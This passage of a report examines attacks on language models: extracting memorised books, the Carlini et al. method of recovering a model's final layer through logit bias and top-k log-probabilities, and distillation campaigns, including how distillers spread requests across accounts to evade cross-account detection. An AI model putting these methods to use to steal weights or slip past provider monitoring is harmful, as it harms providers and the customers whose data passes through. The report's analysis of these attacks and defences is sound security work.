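A five-word match is far shorter than the usual 37 words. "At the end of the day" has six words, and a model can write it without having memorised a novel. With 100 outputs for every excerpt, the model writes about 100 times the length of the book, which gives it many opportunities to match a short phrase by accident. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek covered 39% of Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, but its longest match in a single output was 18 words. In 24 of 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage between 20% and 51% but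 no single-output match of more than 20 words.

The prompt may also reveal the answer. Suppose a book contains the sentence "Anna and Tom left the red house at dawn", and the summary reads "At dawn Anna leaves the red house; her brother Tom goes too." A good writer who had never seen the book could produce all nine words of the original from the summary. The filter would not remove those words, because the summary and the sentence share no run of five words.

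Cooper argues that the researchers should have repeated the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, where any coverage would be a false positive. The test with computer-generated stories gives some idea of how common false positives might be, since GPT-4o still covered 19% of *The Handmaid's Tale* and Gemini 28%. But these figures are not a clean measure of false positives, because the models had probably memorised parts of that book. Gemini produced one matching run of 64 words.

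Another version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, apparently a revision, includes three tests that bear on these objections. In one, they compared each book with outputs written for an unrelated book and found an average coverage of 11%, well below their main results. This comparison tests for accidental matches but not for leaks from the prompt, because the prompts summarised a different book. In another, they found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled its excerpt and the length of the longest match. This test provides little evidence about the short matches, which are the ones Cooper objects to.

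The third test, which breaks coverage down by match length, is the most useful. In the Murakami experiments, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Since average coverage was 49%, the long runs made up about 3% of the average book. When the models were fine-tuned on the same author, the share was about 0.6%.

Runs of at least 50 words made up an unusually large share of a few books: 69% of *Coraline* and 44% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight* with GPT-4o, and 42% of *Sapiens* with Gemini. These runs easily meet the usual standard. The claim that a fine-tuned model can reproduce most of a copyrighted book therefore holds for *Coraline*, but the evidence doesn't support it for most of the other books.

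The results are also good evidence that longer matches don't come from the prompt. Of GPT-4o's matching runs of more than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt summarised. The agreement between models is less convincing. Liu and colleagues found that all three models covered much the same words, which they attribute to shared training data. But all three received the same summaries, so leaks from the prompt could explain some of the agreement.

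Cooper's remaining objections concern the attack's cost and the text it recovers. Liu and colleagues do not report what their experiments cost, but Cooper estimates at least $11,500 for GPT-4o alone, or about $140 per book. The attacker gets fragments mixed with other text and often out of order, and needs the book both to write the summaries and to recognise the genuine passages. Because it works only for someone who already has the text, the method does not give readers a way around paywalls, a concern Liu and colleagues raise.

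### When the author runs the extraction

An author may use these methods herself if she suspects that a company trained a model on her novel. She is still the defender in this report's sense, like the illustrator who perturbs her own drawings, but the company may call her prompts an attack, and her lawyer may offer the results to a court as proof.

Unlike a pirate, who wants a complete, readable copy for less than the price of the book, she already has the book, can pay more, and may need only a few passages long enough to rule out coincidence. She can also use methods that require the original text, which are useless to a pirate. The fine-tuning results for *Coraline* are therefore strong evidence that GPT-4o memorised the book, even though the method is a poor way to steal it. False positives matter more to her because the company's experts will look for them. The 100-word minimum that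 Ahmed and colleagues used would suit her well, but coverage based on five-word matches could damage her case.

Her results may also suggest where the company got the book. Liu and colleagues found 80 of their 81 test books in two well-known collections of pirated books. However, most of the long passages they extracted could have come from ordinary web pages. When they searched two large collections of web text for their longest passages, ignoring capital letters and punctuation, only 13% of those over 150 words were missing. About 90% had no exact match, which by itself seems to suggest that the models had trained on complete books.

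A company can object that ordinary customers would not jailbreak or fine-tune a model to recover a book. Ahmed and colleagues agree that such methods may matter when a court decides on infringement. The objection is relevant to how often the public receives copies, but it does not explain how the model learned the text. It is also weaker for Grok 3, which produced most of the first Harry Potter book after a plain request.

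Two United States court rulings in 2025 gave authors a reason to collect this evidence. The judges in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta* held that training on books can, within limits, be fair use, an exception to copyright. Both noted that the authors had not brought compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. Cooper published the reply to Liu and colleagues because people involved in current or possible lawsuits wanted to cite their paper.

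Liu and colleagues, including a professor at Columbia Law School, argue that weak safeguards could also count against a company. When American courts allowed Google to scan library books, they considered how well it protected the scans. If customers can easily extract whole passages from a model, a court might decide that the model harms the market for the books. Cooper's points about cost and missing text matter here because the argument depends on how easy extraction is.

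### Two rulings on whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, a German court ruled on a claim by GEMA, which manages music rights, that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the court found that both the text memorised inside a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. Simple prompts had been enough to extract the lyrics. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

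In the same month, the High Court of England and Wales decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Liu and colleagues, the court found no infringement in the United Kingdom because the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". They argue that the court might have decided differently if Getty had shown that the weights contained copies. That is plausible, since the quoted reason is about what the model stores. But extracting novels from language models is weak evidence of what Stable Diffusion stores. The roughly 100 training pictures that researchers had extracted from an early version of Stable Diffusion are more direct evidence.

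Whether a model contains copies of books matters partly because copyright applies country by country. A British court cannot hear a claim that rests only on copying in another country. But if the model itself contains copies, a company that trains it in the United States and offers it in Britain may be bringing those copies into Britain. The company would then need a defence under British law, even if an American court had accepted the training as fair use.

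## Copying a model through its public interface

An attacker may want to copy the language model itself, which the provider has spent heavily to build and keeps secret, rather than extract a novel that belongs to its author. The provider is then the defender. The attacker is again a paying customer with black-box access, though some services also return token probabilities. The provider can change the interface at any time, but it cannot take back answers it has already sent.

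*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals an attacker may have. An attacker who wants fidelity tries to build a model that gives the same output as the original for every input, ideally by recovering the original's weights. An attacker who wants accuracy only needs a model that performs a particular task about as well as the original, and can get one by training it to imitate the original's answers.

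### Reading a layer from the output scores

A language model's last layer computes the scores for all possible next tokens as

z = W · g(p)

where g(p) is the hidden vector, a list of h numbers that the rest of the network computes from the prompt p. W is a fixed matrix with a row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In the smallest version of Llama, an open model from Meta, W turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores, so the scores cannot vary independently.

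A toy model with five tokens and h = 2 shows what this reveals. The attacker sees only the last three columns of the table.

| Token | Row of W | Scores for prompt 1, g = (1, 2) | Scores for prompt 2, g = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 3, g = (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | −5 |

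In every row, the third score is twice the second minus the first. Three unrelated lists of five numbers would almost never fit this pattern. Every new list the attacker collects will also be a mixture of the first two. The rank is the largest number of lists of which none is a mixture of the others, so it stays at 2, which is the hidden size. The attacker can also predict unseen scores. If a fourth prompt gives A and B scores of 2 and 3, the mixture must be 1.4 times the first list plus 0.2 times the second, so C, D and E score 5, 1 and 1.

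He also has most of what he needs to know about W. The first two lists, placed side by side as columns, equal W times a 2-by-2 matrix G whose columns are the two hidden vectors. He doesn't know G, and more prompts won't reveal it, because a model with the last layer W·G and hidden vectors G⁻¹·g(p) would produce the same scores. For the smallest Llama, W has 131 million entries, about 2% of the model's weights, and the unknown G has about 17 million.

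Computers round their results, so in a real model the later lists are only approximately mixtures of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the singular values of all the lists together, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and look for a sudden drop in these values. For five of six open models, this gave the hidden size to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 dimensions.

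### What the attack cost, and what the providers changed

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens to steer the model's wording. A large bias B brings any token i into the top five. If y is a log-probability the service returns and R is a reference token without a bias, then

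zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Suppose the bias B is 20, token i has a log-probability of −0.1 and R has one of −5. The difference is 4.9, so without the bias token i would score 20 − 4.9 = 15.1 less than R. One query can reveal four scores this way. To find a hidden size of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 scores for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes roughly a million queries.

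OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five models. The next table shows the cost in dollars.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size found | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

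OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Carlini and colleagues write that recovering the layer worked on all five models, but elsewhere they say they did not carry it out on three, to keep the weights secure. On ada and babbage, the typical error was at most 0.0007 after correction for G, compared with about 0.02 for random weights on open models.

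OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them, so this attack no longer works. Every fix has a drawback. Removing the bias feature stops the attack, but other developers had used it for purposes such as making a model keep to a fixed format. Letting customers use either the bias or the log-probabilities, but not both in the same query, still allows the attack but makes it about ten times as expensive. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful to everyone. A provider can also add fake dimensions to the last layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

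The attack surprised people because it was the first to recover exact weights from a commercial model. Its practical value was small because one layer is not enough to run the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers underneath. They left open whether such attacks could ever be a greater danger to providers than distillation, which is what providers have complained about in 2026.

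### Training a student on the answers

In distillation, a developer collects a "teacher" model's answers and trains a "student" model on them:

minimise over θ: −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here x is a prompt, y is the teacher's answer and θ are the student's weights. This is the ordinary way to train a language model, except that the teacher generates the training text. The student can have a completely different design, and its developer doesn't need to know anything about the teacher's weights.

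A developer who lacks a good grader for reinforcement learning can also ask the teacher, a stronger model, to score the student's answers. The student tries many answers and learns from the ones that score highly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes grading requests of this kind, which the company attributes to DeepSeek.

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student model very little, while the reasoning may show every step over thousands of tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore encrypt this reasoning when they send it to developers. Both say that distillers have still obtained some of it, and both have since tightened their protections.

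### The campaigns that providers and agencies describe

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model drew wide attention. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against three Chinese companies. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

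Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributes the largest to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total. It also accuses Moonshot of forwarding customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saving some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

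If that account is correct, the forwarding also harmed third parties. Anthropic says that conversations DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of users. A customer who chose Kimi had no reason to expect Anthropic to receive her data.

In the same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI named the three companies from February, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies write that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data the company obtained through distillation.

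OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes activity that began at a low level in early July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted a pattern for extracting reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that related prompts came from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, which OpenAI had shut down by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether a single actor was behind all of it.

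### How much of this is established

Almost all these figures come from the companies that made the accusations. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request metadata and traces of the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This would be good evidence if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic published only its conclusions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI also offered no hard evidence linking the campaign to Moonshot. OpenAI described the extraction attempts as "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI did not disclose how many attempts succeeded,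 which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

Security researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026 and found that outsiders could obtain encrypted reasoning. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses they reported. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer launch the same attacks. This independent evidence makes the providers' account of the method credible, but it does not show who used it.

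The government advisory carries more weight than a company's blog post, since the agencies may have their own intelligence. But it is not clearly independent of the companies, because Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. The advisory also contains a mistake about dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. Later updates to V3 might explain the entry, but then the period is wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can run without an account because OpenAI has published its weights.

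It is harder to establish how much the Chinese laboratories gained than how many requests they sent. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company cannot quantify them precisely. Anthropic later wrote that distillation significantly improved models in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. It has not shown how much the accused companies' models improved.

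*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, questions the importance of distillation. The reported numbers of exchanges are small compared with all the synthetic training data that developers generate through American services, and they are a crude measure of the exchanges' effect. Researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers make a student model worse, so using them well takes research of its own. On this view, a laboratory that distils successfully must already be quite capable.

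On the public figures, DeepSeek is the weakest case for the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy. Anthropic attributed less than 1% of the February exchanges to DeepSeek. That count covers only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected, so DeepSeek may have taken much more elsewhere. The 151 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would support the claim far better, if the attribution is correct.

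Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret these events. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the company has long supported restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. Anthropic argues that if Chinese laboratories progressed quickly despite the restrictions because they copied American models, their progress is not evidence that the restrictions have failed. The argument may be right, but Anthropic's interest in it gives outsiders another reason to want to see the records.

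### The replies, and the case that this is ordinary practice

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it reported the February accusations. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Anthropic named it again in October. China's government rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

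Critics also object to the word "attack". Everyone involved agrees that distillation is a standard technique. American companies routinely use it on their own models, and some also use it on other companies' models. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that the accusers face widespread complaints about training on other people's work without permission. An author whose novel a company copied from a pirate site may think it inconsistent for that company to describe copying its model's answers as theft.

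This comparison exposes a double standard, but it doesn't settle whether either practice is acceptable. The legal question is also open. Providers' terms of use forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, but breaking a contract is not necessarily a crime. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, attributes to Anthropic the claim that distilling its models is illegal and examines whether it is.

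Anthropic says that the resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and use access keys stolen from other customers. This would be wrong whatever the buyers used the answers for. Most of the alleged fraud was the resellers' doing, so the laboratories' responsibility depends on what they knew. A laboratory that bought access openly, in its own name, and then trained on the answers would only be breaking the terms of service.

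Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that distillation is dangerous because the student does not inherit the teacher's safeguards. That is clearly true of filters that run outside the model, since training on its answers does not copy them. A distiller can also leave refusals out of the training data. But any capable model without safeguards poses the same danger, however its developer trained it, and a developer who distils can add safeguards afterwards.

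### Why defenders look across accounts

A jailbreak filter can check a single request and its answer for harmful content, but a distiller's request may contain nothing harmful. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as a careful data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many honest customers also want. The distillation campaign was recognizable because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

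Detecting a distiller resembles detecting a watermark, because both involve adding up many weak signals. Suppose one account in a thousand belongs to a distiller, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a distiller as from anyone else. After one such request, the odds that the account belongs to a distiller are still only about 1 to 500. If requests are independent, each further one doubles the odds, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour. But if a distiller spreads the 20 requests over 20 accounts, the odds for each account stay at about 1 to 500. To combine the evidence, the provider has to find out that the accounts belong together.

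The reported campaigns show how thinly the requests can be spread. These averages follow from the providers' figures.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day (Anthropic) | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Moonshot, ten days (Anthropic) | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 5 or 6 |
| Partly linked to Moonshot, two days (OpenAI) | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 2 |

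A per-account usage limit might have slowed Alibaba, but it would not have affected the other two campaigns, in which the average account sent no more requests than a person might. OpenAI's figure includes only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so those users may have sent others.

Providers look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method, similar wording or synchronised timing. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than expected at their price. They also want companies to share their findings, because a distiller can split a campaign across several providers and cloud platforms so that each sees only a small part of it.

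The resellers make linking difficult. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Banning accounts is not enough, because the network opens new ones. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A single account can therefore serve several distillers and some ordinary users at the same time.

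Linking also does not work against a distiller who never contacts the provider. Resellers save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them to laboratories. Each conversation may have been a genuine user's request, in which case the provider had no unusual pattern to detect when it took place.

### Anthropic's claim of a 90 to 99% cut

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extract from Claude by 90–99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the safeguards restrict the movement of reasoning between accounts, block extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and deter persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic says it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins.

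KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform and without an independent audit, and that distillers may have moved to other providers. A provider can also count only the extraction it detects, so if distillers have found a method that Anthropic misses, the measured amount would fall even though the real amount had not.

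The range from 90% to 99% is wide. If a campaign as large as Alibaba's lost 90% of its data, it would keep the equivalent of 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three February campaigns together. If it lost 99%, it would keep 1.5 million. Anthropic says a distiller can gain much from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so this difference could decide whether a campaign is worthwhile. The claim also covers only reasoning, so a distiller can still train on final answers and finished code, which every customer receives.

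Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it does not know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques. But the company can respond after copiers change their techniques, and it has already extended one of its restrictions to all customers of its newest models.

### What honest customers pay

That restriction affects developers who build software on Claude. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for these developers, explains that the interface now returns an error if a program sends back encrypted reasoning after changing an earlier part of the conversation. Many programs make such changes for good reasons, such as summarising old messages to save space or giving the model a new tool halfway through a task. Their developers must now either rewrite the programs or let the interface discard the reasoning,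 in which case the model works without it and may use considerably more tokens.

On several models, Anthropic first applied the rule only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone. Some models have a related rule that only the account that produced a piece of reasoning can use it. This also benefits customers, because encrypted reasoning may contain private information, which the rule protects if someone leaks or shares a transcript.

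Filters also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At that rate, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 wrongly blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a researcher who asks for detailed solutions to thousands of similar problems looks much more like a distiller than someone who asks for a recipe does.

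Searching for patterns across accounts puts small customers with unusual habits at similar risk. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because resellers exploited those routes most often. Students and new companies, who have the least money and the shortest records, therefore face more checks. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2024 that a provider must pool everyone's queries to catch one attacker behind many accounts, which creates a privacy risk. Sharing signals between companies extends that risk to customers who deliberately keep their work with different providers separate.

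The agencies' advice to subtly alter answers for suspected distillers could do the most harm to customers suspected by mistake. A customer whose request is blocked gets an error and can complain, but one who is quietly given a worse answer may build on it without ever finding out. Distillers are better prepared, since the agencies themselves say the Chinese companies run systems that check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.
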